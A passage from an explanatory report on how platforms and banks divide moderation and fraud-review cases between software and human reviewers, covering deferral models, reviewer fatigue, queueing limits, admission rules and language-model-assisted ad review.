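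The table shows the average cost of errors per 100 alerts, counting each missed fraud as 1. The alert level is the share of honest applications that the first model flagged. "Separate models" is a competing method that trains one model per analyst and gives each alert to the best analyst who still has capacity.

| Alert level | False alarms equal to one missed fraud | Software alone | Random assignment | Separate models | DeCCaF |
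|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The researchers report that error costs fell by 8.4% on average. Compared with random assignment alone, the reduction works out to about 13% from the figures in the table. In the first row, however, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs, which could easily be luck. When missed frauds were as costly as in that row, the model of the analysts did worse than chance at predicting which of their decisions would be correct.

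*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) is a related test that gives more reason for caution. It created 50 simulated fraud analysts and 300 test scenarios from the same kind of account applications. The scenarios varied in batch size, the share of cases that people could take, and the number of absent analysts. The tests did not include DeCCaF. They compared a simple rule with two earlier methods that predict each analyst's errors. The rule declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, gave the next highest to analysts at random, and accepted the rest.

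With a mixed team, software alone had a loss of 918, where a missed fraud counted as 1 and a false alarm as about 0.05. Random assignment reduced the loss to between 746 and 768, depending on the scenario. The two methods that modelled each analyst reduced it only to between 765 and 790. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts tended to miss them. A real bank would have the same problem, because each of its analysts also sees few frauds.

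Modelling the analysts worked better when their behaviour was simpler. With a team that relied on only a few details of each application, assigning whole batches at once had a loss of 737 to 755, compared with 752 to 766 for random assignment. Larger batches made little difference for the mixed team. With no absences, equal workloads and 20% of cases going to people, the whole-batch method had a loss of 789 with batches of 250 and 782 with batches of 5,000. A bank would gain little by making customers wait for the larger batch to fill.

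In both studies, a formula determined when a simulated analyst made a mistake. In the second row of the table above, these analysts rejected about 28% of the honest applications they saw. Real analysts may be easier or harder to predict, so the tests can't show how much money a bank would save. They do suggest that a bank should compare any assignment method with random assignment before paying for it.

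### Rare violations in long runs of harmless cases

The simulations also leave out how one case affects a reviewer's judgement of the next. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images like luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found a target stopped searching sooner.

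If the same happens in moderation, the mix of posts in a batch affects what share of violations reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 posts that the software cleared, and 100 of them break the rules. If reviewers miss 30% of those, they find 70, and the company underestimates the number of violations its software missed by 30%. The size of the effect in moderation is uncertain, because reading a post is different from searching an image.

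Some of these misses may be slips rather than failures to notice. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer, so an undo button is a simple precaution. A platform can also mix likely violations or known test cases into a batch of mostly harmless posts, although each one takes time that could go to an undecided case.

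### Fatigue

Reviewers can also become less accurate when they work too long. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study of mammogram readers in which the share of cancers they found fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings.

The researchers built a routing method called FALCON, which takes this decline into account. It counts the cases a reviewer has already handled and sends her fewer when her accuracy is likely to have dropped. In the simulation, accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then follows

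w(n) = w_low + (w_peak − w_low) / (1 + exp(k(n − m)))

where n is the number of cases she has reviewed, m is the midpoint of the decline and k is its steepness. With a peak accuracy of 100%, a low of 70%, a steepness of 0.1 and a midpoint of 75 cases, she is right about 98% of the time after 50 cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions. It earns a reward for each correct final decision, whether the reviewer or the software made it, and a penalty if the reviewer's share of the cases falls outside set limits. Assigning cases is difficult because giving the reviewer an easy case now makes them less accurate on a hard one later.

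Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including everyday objects and colon tissue. They measured accuracy averaged over different divisions of work between the person and the software. On each set, FALCON scored 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best rival method. On the everyday objects, it led by about 2.5 points when the simulated reviewer's accuracy stayed above 80%, and by 4.2 points when the reviewer's accuracy fell from over 90% to under 50% within 80 steps. FALCON had not trained on either pattern of fatigue.

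FALCON's advantage depends on the assumed fatigue curve. The simulation assumed that every case tired the reviewer equally, that the reviewer never recovered during a session, and that mistakes did not depend on how hard an image was. The researchers also applied the mammogram readers' decline to the colon images, and FALCON again did best, but the decisions were still simulated. None of the data came from moderation or fraud detection. The tests therefore support tracking fatigue when assigning cases, but a platform can't use them to predict when its own reviewers will tire.

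### Displayed scores and time pressure

Fraud analysts often see the model's score while they decide. The score can help them notice something they would have missed, but they may also follow it when it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists by giving them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified about 82% and 46% correctly, so experience reduced the bias but did not remove it.

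The evidence from fraud detection is mixed on whether a model's advice helps analysts. In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) had fraud analysts judge real transactions with and without a model's score. The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the transaction data. The FiFAR paper, by Alves and colleagues, cites a later experiment on online shopping as a sign that a model's advice may make analysts both faster and more accurate.

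In their simulation, a bank lost more when its analysts were heavily swayed by the software's score, even though their average accuracy was about the same as the standard group's. With random assignment and equal workloads, the swayed team had a loss of 813 to 816, compared with 731 to 742 for the standard team. The swayed analysts repeated more of the software's mistakes instead of correcting them. A bank could have analysts record a first judgement before they see the score, but this would slow reviews.

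Time pressure probably makes automation bias worse, because reading a score is faster than reading a conversation. Even so, faster reviews can be worthwhile. If the invented platform cuts its average review from two minutes to 90 seconds, each reviewer decides 240 cases a day instead of 180. Suppose a post has a score of 0.30, and a missed violation counts as 10 points of harm and a wrongful removal as 4. A reviewer with a 10% error rate prevents an average of 2.22 points more harm than the software, or about 400 points over 180 such posts. With 240 posts, she prevents the same total if her error rate rises to just under 20%. In practice her error rate would have to stay lower than that, because the extra 60 posts come from further down the ranking and reviewing them prevents less harm.

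### How many cases a reviewer can handle

A sustainable limit should be based on how a reviewer's accuracy changes during her shift. To measure this, a platform has to place cases of similar difficulty at random points in the shift and compare her answers with reliable ones. Comparing her morning decisions with her afternoon ones doesn't work if a ranked queue gives her the worst posts first. The platform also has to vary breaks, night work and changes of task to learn which of them help.

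The limit also depends on the cases. Suppose a reviewer follows the fatigue curve in the example above, and each review counts as a loss of 1 point. A post with a score of 0.15 is worth reviewing only while her error rate is below about 10%, and her error rate passes that level after 68 cases. A post with a score of 0.30 is worth reviewing up to an error rate of 31%, which she never reaches. After 68 cases, the platform should stop sending her posts that score 0.15 but can keep sending those that score 0.30. A single daily limit would either let her continue with low-scoring posts that are no longer worth reviewing or stop her while higher-scoring posts still are.

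Case counts are misleading when cases differ in difficulty. Alves and colleagues warn that an assignment method may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, which would lower her measured accuracy and make her weaker colleagues look better. She may also tire sooner. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases so that the company can compare analysts fairly.

A reviewer can keep making correct decisions about violent or sexual material while the work harms her health, so her accuracy is not enough to judge how much of it she should review. The platform needs a separate limit on her exposure, based on medical advice and her own reports, and should apply it even when the queue is long.

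Any lower limit reduces capacity. If the platform's forty reviewers each decide 140 cases a day instead of 180, they review 5,600 in total instead of 7,200. To keep reviewing 7,200, the platform would need 52 reviewers.

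## Matching reviewer hours to the flow of cases

If 52 reviewers each decide 140 cases a day, they can handle 7,280, so 7,200 cases would keep them busy 99% of the time. But cases don't arrive at an even pace, and a team with almost no spare time takes very long to clear the backlog from a busy hour.

### Why waits grow so quickly

Utilisation, written u, is the share of reviewers' available time that they spend on cases. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, and review times vary randomly around an average. Over a long period, the queue grows from n cases to n + 1 as often as it shrinks back, which makes n + 1 cases u times as likely as n. The average number of cases ahead of a new one is then u/(1 − u), so

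mean wait = u / (1 − u) × mean review time

The average wait is four times the length of a review at 80% utilisation, 19 times at 95%, and 99 times at 99%. The table shows these waits for two-minute reviews, along with the waits when forty reviewers share one queue, which come from a longer formula with the same assumptions.

| Utilisation | Wait in review times, one reviewer | Wait, one reviewer | Wait, forty reviewers sharing a queue |
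|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 90% | 9 | 18 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 95% | 19 | 38 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 99% | 99 | 3 hours 18 minutes | 4.6 minutes |

Suppose a burst of reports leaves ten extra cases in a single reviewer's queue. At 80% utilisation, she has a fifth of her time free to clear them, so they take about 100 minutes. At 99%, she has a hundredth free, and the same ten cases take more than 33 hours. Another burst will probably arrive before she finishes.

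Forty reviewers who share one queue wait less often for work and leave fewer cases waiting than they would in separate teams, because anyone who is free can take the next case. If a company splits them into ten language teams of four, each at 95% utilisation, the average wait for a case rises from 40 seconds to almost nine minutes.

In an example Makhijani and colleagues give from Facebook's simulator, reviewers in Texas handled queue A, while reviewers in India and the Philippines handled queues B and C. Managers were considering moving queue B to Texas, for reasons such as time zones. In the simulation, the move raised utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6% and average turnaround from 189 to 1,343 seconds (about 3 to 22 minutes).

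Total reviewer hours stayed at 1,660, but the hours spent without a case fell from 59 under the old arrangement to seven under the new one. A manager who looked only at utilisation would have approved the move. The one-reviewer formula predicts a ninefold rise in turnaround between those two levels of utilisation, and the simulation produced a sevenfold rise. The match is partly luck, since Facebook's arrivals and staffing change by the hour and its reviewers share several queues. Facebook's simulator can also add a sudden load, such as 200 hours of extra cases, to show managers how a queue would recover.

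A company can keep urgent waits short without paying reviewers to sit idle. Suppose urgent cases fill 60% of a reviewer's time, and she takes a low-priority case whenever no urgent one is waiting. She is busy all day, but under the same assumptions an urgent case waits only 2.5 review times on average. The low-priority cases wait longer as a result, so this works only if some of them can wait indefinitely or expire.

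### When more cases arrive than reviewers can decide

The formula has no answer at 100% utilisation or above, because the queue then never settles around an average length. Singh and colleagues write the condition for a stable queue as

λ·r < k·μ

where λ is the number of decisions the software makes in a period, r is the share it sends to people, k is the number of reviewers, and μ is the number of cases each can decide. The invented platform scores 2,000,000 posts a day, and its forty reviewers decide 180 cases each, so r has to stay below 0.36%. The platform flags 1%. If it admits all 20,000 flagged cases to the queue, it adds 12,800 to the backlog each day, or 15,800 once reviewers have set aside time for the mandatory cases.

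Reordering the cases cannot clear that backlog. A good ranking ensures that the least harmful cases are the ones left waiting, but the backlog grows just as fast. The platform has to admit fewer cases, add reviewer hours or let some cases leave the queue undecided.

If a platform admits exactly as many cases as its reviewers can decide, utilisation is 100% and random bursts of cases still build up into a backlog. A platform that has time for 4,200 discretionary cases a day and aims for 95% utilisation should admit about 3,990.

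Reviewers may also ration their attention without being told to. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI-written drafts while other tasks wait. Each extra minute of checking delays the rest of the queue, so in the model reviewers check fewer drafts as the queue grows, but still check those where errors would be serious. That is sensible if they can tell which drafts are risky. But the review threshold that staff apply when busy may then differ from the company's official one.

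### Admitting cases according to the length of the queue

Lykouris and Weng's method, BACID, accounts for congestion in the review queue when deciding which posts to admit. It sorts posts into types, such as posts that contain a particular ambiguous word, and admits a post when the loss that a review would avoid is larger than the congestion the post would add.

1. The software leaves a new post up if posts of its type are harmless on average and removes it otherwise. This decision stands unless a reviewer changes it.
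2. The software calculates the loss expected if nobody reviews the post. This is r·ℓ, where r is the expected loss per period from the better automatic decision and ℓ is the number of periods in which people will view the post.
3. It counts the posts of the same type already waiting, Q, and admits the new one if β·r·ℓ ≥ Q. The constant β sets how much congestion the platform accepts.
4. When a reviewer is free, she gets the oldest post from the type with the highest μ·Q, where μ is the speed at which reviewers decide posts of that type.

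Suppose a platform has two types of post and people view both for 200 periods. Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(number of types × longest viewing time), which is 1/√(2 × 200), or 0.05. If an ambiguous post loses 4 points per period on average, β·r·ℓ is 0.05 × 4 × 200 = 40, so the platform admits such posts to review until more than 40 are waiting. If a clearer type loses 0.5 points per period on average, the platform stops admitting those posts once more than five are waiting.

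When half the reviewers go home, both queues fill up and the platform stops admitting posts until there is room again, so it doesn't need to forecast arrivals or staffing. The queue limits also direct reviewers toward more harmful types of post, because those types are allowed longer queues and reviewers take posts from long queues first.

Lykouris and Weng prove an upper limit on BACID's regret, the extra loss per period compared with an idealised platform that has the same number of reviewers but no delay between admitting a post and reviewing it. The limit grows with the square root of the longest time people view a post, so if posts stay in circulation 100 times as long, it is ten times as high. With a fixed threshold, regret can grow a hundredfold in the same case. They also show that no rule of this general kind can guarantee slower growth than the square root.

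Their proof includes a simple case in which sending every post to reviewers does almost as badly as sending none. One post arrives each period, and a reviewer needs two periods on average to decide it. An ideal platform reviews half the posts and avoids half the loss. A platform that sends every post to review suffers at least two-thirds of the loss, because the queue keeps growing and reviewers reach most posts after people have stopped viewing them.

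The simulations ran for 500,000 periods with two types of post. Nine reviewers worked for 4,000 periods, then two for the next 1,000, and the pattern repeated. On average, the reviewers had time for about 63% of the posts. Lykouris and Weng compared BACID with five rules that ignore the queue: review nothing, review everything, review only the first type, review only the second, and admit a share of posts that changes with the known arrival rates and staffing. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. The other five rules had much higher regret, which generally rose in proportion to how long people viewed the posts.

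The last rule's failure is the most informative. The rule adjusts to every change in staffing, but it admits as many posts as reviewers can handle on average, which means 100% utilisation. It can't adjust when a few more posts than expected arrive together.

These tests are weak evidence of how much a real platform would gain, because the simulated reviewers never make mistakes, the costs are invented, and the software is given the average loss for each type. A further version estimates that loss from reviewers' decisions. The method also counts only waiting posts of the same type, so it admits a trivial post if there are no others of that type in the queue. This does no harm with two types, but with 50,000 it could fill the queue with trivial posts. Lykouris and Weng therefore suggest counting posts in larger groups with similar review times.

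### A simulated payment system with a small team of analysts

The most detailed test of staffing and queue rules for payments uses PixSim, a simulator of Brazil's instant payments that Zeimarani and colleagues published in September 2026. It simulates 1.08 million accounts and about 36 million transfers over 30 days. They fitted it to central bank statistics, including the share of disputed money that victims recovered in 2025.

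Software can let a transfer through, block it, or hold it for an analyst, and a held transfer settles if no analyst decides in time. After a fraudulent transfer settles, criminals start moving the money on within about three minutes, so victims recover little. When the software let every transfer through, victims lost 78.5% of the money at stake.

Zeimarani and colleagues found no public figures for analysts' speed or accuracy, so they assumed them. Their analyst takes alerts in order of arrival and typically needs six minutes for each. She refuses 85% of transfers from hijacked accounts, but only 55% of those in which a criminal has talked the customer into paying, and 3% of honest transfers. Every result about team size depends on these figures.

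### Putting the same hours where the alerts are

The cheapest improvement in the simulation was a different shift plan, which required no extra analyst hours. Spreading analysts evenly over the day let 52% of alerts expire. Scheduling them in proportion to the number of transfers at each hour reduced this to 2%, and victims' losses fell from about 27% of the money at stake to 12%. Halving the team under the better schedule raised losses to 32%, so the even schedule increased losses by about three-quarters as much as halving the team did.

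Scheduling analysts to match arrivals can let a team decide more alerts in the same number of hours. Suppose a bank gets 50 alerts an hour during eight busy hours and 12.5 an hour during the other sixteen. An analyst can decide ten an hour, and the bank can pay for 72 analyst hours a day. With three analysts on duty all day, the team can decide only 30 of the 50 alerts that arrive each busy hour. If the bank can hold a transfer for only 30 minutes, roughly 150 alerts expire each day, while analysts are idle for more than half of their time in the quiet hours. If the bank instead schedules six analysts in busy hours and an average of 1.5 in quiet ones, it uses the same 72 hours, and analysts are busy about 83% of the time in both periods.

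However, staffing in exact proportion to the number of alerts leaves the quiet hours slightly understaffed. When a single analyst works at 83% utilisation, alerts wait five review times on average, or 30 minutes, but the wait is much shorter with six analysts at the same utilisation. A bank should therefore give the small night team more spare time than the evening team. Brazil's longer hold at night helps with this.

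The plan also moves work into evenings, weekends and paydays. This is harder on the analysts, and a bank may have to pay them more for those hours. A platform with reviewers in several countries can cover some of the busy hours with people working a normal day in another time zone, if they know the language.

### Fixed and queue-aware rules at different team sizes

PixSim also compared rules for choosing which transfers to hold. Under the fixed rule, software held transfers above one score and blocked those above a higher score. Under the queue-aware rule, the software raised the score needed for a hold as the queue grew, but it never blocked a transfer without an analyst.

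With six analysts, victims lost 12.1% of the money at stake under the fixed rule and 22.1% under the queue-aware rule. The difference of 10 percentage points had a 95% interval of 9.1 to 11.0 across 20 simulated runs. The fixed rule did better because software blocked the most suspicious transfers immediately, without using analyst time.

With three analysts, the results under the two rules did not differ significantly (32.0% and 31.4%). Under the fixed rule, the software kept sending the same number of alerts to half as many people, and 77% of the alerts expired, compared with 12% under the queue-aware rule.

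The next table shows how the change developed as the team shrank. It covers only ten of the runs, so the figures for six and three analysts differ slightly from those above.

| Analysts | Money lost, fixed rule | Money lost, queue-aware rule | Alerts expired, fixed rule | Alerts expired, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13.1% | 22.0% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 22.4% | 19% | 1% |
| 4 | 29.0% | 24.4% | 59% | 3% |
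| 3 | 34.1% | 31.9% | 77% | 12% |

Zeimarani and colleagues could not confirm that the queue-aware rule outperforms the fixed rule with four analysts. It had initially appeared clearly better, but they doubted the result because they had picked it out as striking after looking at several team sizes. They decided in advance what would count as confirmation and ran ten more simulations, and the advantage shrank to 1.7 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 5.1. A bank can conclude that the fixed rule loses its advantage when analysts are scarce, but not that it should switch rules at a particular team size.

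Under the fixed rule, the alerts would keep five analysts busy, so four should have time for about 80% of them, but they decided only 41% before they expired. The likely reason is that analysts took alerts in order of arrival. In an overloaded queue, this sends them to the alerts with the least time left, and some of those transfers settle before the analyst has finished. PixSim didn't test other orders, but a bank could have analysts skip alerts they can't finish in time.

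The comparison also mixes two differences, because one rule responds to the queue and the other can block. A bank could both block the highest-scoring cases and raise the threshold for a hold as the queue grows. The researchers did not test that combination, so the results are no reason to choose between the two features.

The loss figures may also overstate how well the fixed rule would work for a single bank. PixSim assumes that every bank follows the same rule, so software also scores the transfers criminals use to pass on stolen money. Stopping one of these transfers keeps the money where the recovery scheme can find it. A bank that acts alone mostly has to rely on stopping the victim's own transfer. With three analysts, the queue-aware rule stopped 40.2% of the money at that point, compared with 24.4% for the fixed rule.

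The safety of automatic blocking also depends on how accurate the model's scores are. With the standard model, the fixed rule led to the refusal of about 400 honest transfers in 20 days, about 360 of them by analysts. With the weakest model tested, software refused about 423,000 honest transfers. By the researchers' estimate, fraud losses and the harm to honest customers then added up to 7.8 times the money that victims stood to lose, so doing nothing would have been better. Nobody has published figures on how well real banks' models do at this task, and Zeimarani and colleagues consider their standard model optimistic.

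A larger simulated wave of fraud also overwhelmed the team. With five times as much fraud, the same six analysts and unchanged settings, victims lost between 37% and 59% of the money, depending on the rule. The researchers did not test whether more analysts would have prevented this.

### What to do in overload, and who bears the harm

Once a queue is overloaded, a company can only choose where the harm falls.

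| Measure | What happens to the queue | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold for review | Fewer cases enter | People whom the software's unreviewed mistakes affect |
| Add hours | Reviewers decide more cases | Reviewers, through fatigue and exposure; the company, through pay |
| Group cases | One decision settles many cases | People whose case doesn't belong in the group |
| Close old cases | The backlog falls at once | People who reported a problem and get no decision |
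| Release or leave up by default | Cases leave at the deadline | Fraud victims, and people whom harmful posts target |
| Refuse or hide by default | Cases leave or wait with less risk | Honest customers and authors of harmless posts |

Raising the threshold usually does the least damage if the company removes the cases with the lowest expected loss. The harm is also the easiest to overlook, because nobody opens a file on a case that never entered the queue. Singh and colleagues propose that software raise the threshold automatically, by increasing the error rate allowed in their conformal method until reviewers can handle the number of cases. A bank that normally lets its software release at most 10% of frauds might allow 15% during a surge. Because this raises the limit by half, the bank's managers should decide in advance how far the rate may rise.

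Overtime suits a temporary surge. If the platform's forty reviewers each work two extra productive hours a day, they decide 2,400 more cases daily. That would let them clear 12,000 extra cases from an election in five days, provided their regular hours cover the normal workload. If the platform permanently receives 12,800 more cases a day than its reviewers can decide, the same overtime covers less than a fifth of the excess, and tired reviewers make more mistakes. The platform would have to hire 72 more people. At €1 per review, the additional reviews would cost €12,800 a day, which is worthwhile as long as they prevent more than €1 of harm each.

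Closing old cases is reasonable when a review can no longer achieve anything, for example because nobody views the post any more. Age alone is a poor test, because a five-day-old report may concern a forgotten joke or an account that is still sending threats. Companies also have a duty to decide some cases, including users' notices in the EU and money-laundering alerts. American authorities have penalised U.S. Bank for limiting the number of alerts to suit its staffing and Block for letting alerts pile up.

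Mass closures also distort the figures that managers use. Suppose reviewers decide 7,200 cases after an average of four hours, and the platform closes the other 12,800 unread after 24 hours. The average turnaround is four hours if the platform counts only the decided cases, but the average time in the queue across all cases is 16.8 hours, and nearly two-thirds of them leave without a decision. A platform should report the share of cases it closes unread alongside the turnaround time.

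### Choosing the default outcome

Every queue with a deadline has a default outcome for cases that expire unreviewed, even if nobody chose it. The company can choose it by comparing expected losses, as it does for automatic decisions. If refusing an honest customer costs €20, a bank should refuse an unreviewed €400 transfer when the probability of fraud is above about 5%, and a €50 transfer when it is above about 29%. A single default for all expired alerts is therefore wrong for many of them.

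A Brazilian bank may refuse a held transfer at any time before the window closes, so software could refuse the riskiest waiting transfers in the last minute and let the others settle. This would still be an automatic block, with the same danger if the scores are poor. But analysts would have most of the window to clear honest customers first, whereas an immediate block gives them no time.

A platform has more choices because it can partly restrict a post. While a post waits for review, the platform can leave it visible to the author's followers but stop recommending it to strangers. This prevents some of the harm if the post breaks the rules, but if it doesn't, the author loses some of the audience. The platform therefore has to track how long harmless posts wait, since a temporary limit that lasts nine days has the effect of a penalty.

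Banks have no acceptable default for money-laundering alerts that nobody has reviewed. Closing an alert unread may leave a crime unreported, and freezing the account may leave an innocent customer unable to pay rent. A bank with a growing backlog therefore has to add investigators or review alerts faster.

### A cap with a second route

A company can also limit what enters the queue by making extra submissions burdensome for the sender. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes this for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit documents and AI makes them easy to produce.

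The institution first estimates the work in each submission from things software can count, such as pages, claims and references. The software doesn't judge the submission's quality. The institution divides each count by the usual number for that field, treats anything below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results together. A patent application with twice the usual number of pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

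The institution then caps reviewers' time, for example at 100 hours a week. Reviewers work through submissions in order and carry over whatever they don't finish. Because the cap applies to hours actually worked, it holds even if the score underestimates a difficult case.

Submissions that are unusually large or exceed a person's allowance take a second route, which requires the sender to wait. In Naito's example, the sender waits two hours for each point of the score at an office that checks identity. The application that scores 8 would require sixteen hours if the institution set the ordinary limit at 1. Each wait admits one submission, so a person who generates 100,000 documents would have to wait 100,000 times to submit them all. Naito chose a wait rather than a fee because a fee high enough to deter a rich sender would exclude a poor one.

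The cap protects reviewers from overload, but as Naito proves, it doesn't protect senders from long delays. If the work admitted exceeds the cap on average, the backlog grows without limit. If submissions keep growing by a fixed percentage each year, the institution must admit a smaller and smaller share of them. When the workload grows by 30% a year and staffing is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the problem by only about 2.6 years.

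Naito compared the whole scheme with adding review capacity alone in 100,000 simulated futures. The scheme delayed overload by a median of three years, from year five to year eight, and lasted longer in 91% of the futures. Under pessimistic assumptions about how quickly people learn to get around the score, it lasted longer in only 20%. No institution has tried the scheme, so these percentages reflect the ranges Naito assumed. He offers the waiting office as proof that a route with the right properties is possible, but doesn't recommend it as it stands because it would burden disabled people and those in remote areas.

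A platform or bank could adopt the cap more easily than the second route. Most cases in its queue come from its own models, so it can reduce them by changing a threshold. A two-hour wait wouldn't deter a fraudster trying to steal €10,000. The second route fits user reports better, since one person with a language model could send thousands. A platform could let each verified user file a normal number of reports freely and slow down the rest. It would have to exempt urgent reports, because a teenager whose photographs are spreading can't wait two hours. In the EU, it would also have to keep complaints free and easy to make.

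## Replacing part of human review with language models

A company can also shorten its queue by giving some of the reviewers' work to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Older moderation models learn a rule from thousands of labeled examples and return a score, whereas a language model can take the written policy in its instructions and return a verdict with reasons. When the policy changes, staff can update the instructions the same day, but they still need to retest the model because small changes in wording can alter its decisions.

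The model can work before a reviewer, alongside her or instead of her. In the first case, it removes posts from the queue that it confidently judges harmless. The invented platform flags 20,000 posts a day and can review 4,200 of them. Suppose 6,000 of the flagged posts break the rules, and the model clears 8,400 harmless posts and, by mistake, 180 violations. That leaves 11,420 posts, of which 51% are violations instead of 30%. If reviewers picked posts at random, they would find about 2,140 violations a day, compared with 1,260 without the model. The 180 mistakes do less harm than they seem to, since reviewers would have reached only about 38 of those posts without the model.

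A language model can assist a reviewer by preparing the case. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes models that summarise long comment threads or video transcripts and draft the explanation a user receives. A reviewer can easily correct a clumsy draft, but she can't notice a threat missing from the summary unless she opens the thread. The summary should therefore link each statement to the message it came from.

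When a language model replaces a reviewer, the model makes the decision, and a person sees the case only if someone appeals or the company checks a sample. According to the survey, running a large language model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so companies usually need cheaper software to choose which posts to send to the model.

### Google's review of image ads

Google's advertising business published an early example of such a pipeline. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes its use on 400 million ad images collected over 30 days. The pipeline enforced one policy, which restricts nudity, sexually suggestive images and sexual merchandise.

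1. Software picked out suspicious images. It looked for images similar to known violations, images from accounts with earlier violations, and images that an older model had scored highly.
2. It removed duplicates, inactive ads and images that already had a label, then took a varied sample of the rest. About 400,000 images remained, or 0.1% of the original number.
3. The language model answered a question about each image, such as whether it contained sexually suggestive content. Policy experts had written several versions of the question and tested them on a small labeled set. The engineers then tuned the best version automatically.
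4. Software copied each verdict to near-identical images, which doubled the number of ads labeled as violations.
5. The labeled images became examples for step 1, so the next round could find more images like them.

The pipeline labeled about twice as many images as an older model that didn't use a language model, with higher precision. It helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that violated this policy. The paper does not report the precision itself or how many harmless ads the pipeline blocked.

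Most of the saving came from the funnel, which made the last step feasible by reducing the number of images before the language model reviewed any. At two minutes an image, 74 reviewers with six productive hours a day could have checked the same 400,000 images in 30 days, though the model did it more cheaply. The model could not catch images that the first step missed, however well it applied the policy. Copying verdicts also repeats any mistakes in them, as happens when a human reviewer makes one decision for a whole batch.

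### Describing an ad before judging it

The Google team's next paper, *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (Wallace, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), looks at advertisers instead of single ads. At Meta, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) split the work between two models in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, and they call the Google setting closely related to theirs.

One system uses two models to find ads that lead to a page different from the one advertised. The first model views the ad and the landing page and writes a 200- to 400-word summary of each. The second model uses only these summaries and the policy to decide whether the ad is misleading. When the policy changes, engineers can retrain the second model on text alone, without retraining the first to interpret images and video.

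The two models then train each other. The first model writes 16 versions of its summaries for an ad and earns a reward for each version that leads the second to the right verdict. The second model then trains on the improved summaries. A third model invents summaries of misleading landing pages to give the second more examples.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the system on about 2,000 ads with labels corrected by experts.

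| System | Misleading ads caught | Honest ads passed |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 96.7% | 52.4% |
| One model trained on labeled ads | 93.4% | 73.9% |
| Two models, untrained | 97.8% | 51.7% |
| Two models after three rounds of training | 93.3% | 80.5% |

Splitting the work had no effect by itself, as the third row shows. Training cut the share of honest ads wrongly flagged from 48% to 19%, but raised the share of misleading ads missed from about 2% to 7%. A version trained without real misleading ads did almost as well as the full one, so a platform could start enforcing a new rule before it has collected examples of violations.

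The system would still block far too many honest ads if it were used on every ad on a platform. The precision figures imply that about 77% of the weighted test set was misleading. Suppose instead that only 2% of 10,000 ordinary ads are misleading and the error rates stay the same. The system would catch 187 of the 200 misleading ads and wrongly flag about 1,900 honest ones, so 91% of its flags would be mistakes. It could be useful for ads that other software has already flagged as suspicious, where most cases are violations.

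Relying on its summaries also carries a risk. The researchers rewarded summaries for producing the right verdict but not separately for accuracy, because they found that other limits on the training kept the summaries faithful enough. A reviewer who reads only the summary relies on this being true. The core instructions in the written policy tell the second model to call a link misleading only if the page has a different central topic, offer or intent, so an ad that promises a miracle from a face cream and leads to a shop selling that cream could pass.

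### When reviewers went home in 2020

Platforms tried replacing a large share of human review before language models were good enough for the job. In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent many reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more on automated systems. The companies' reports for the first two quarters of 2020 show what changed.

| Measure | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
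| YouTube: videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube: removals appealed | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| YouTube: videos reinstated after appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury posts | 1.7 million | 0.9 million |
| Instagram: action on child nudity and exploitation | 1.0 million | 0.5 million |

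YouTube removed almost twice as many videos in the later quarter. Users appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25% to about 50%, so reinstatements rose from about 0.7% of removals to 1.4%. These are minimum error rates, since most people whose videos YouTube wrongly removed may never have appealed.

YouTube said it had accepted more mistakes of this kind in sensitive areas, such as child safety and violent extremism, to remove as much harmful material as possible. It also put extra staff on appeals and mostly avoided penalising channels for removals that no person had reviewed. In September, it told the Financial Times that it was bringing back more human moderators.

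Facebook's action on hate speech more than doubled between the two quarters, which the company attributed partly to better detection in more languages. Action on suicide and self-injury fell by almost half because Facebook was short of reviewers. It relied heavily on them to find such posts, and its software used their decisions to find copies. The shortage also meant that Facebook couldn't always offer an appeal and users could often only register that they disagreed, so appeals can't be compared across the two quarters.

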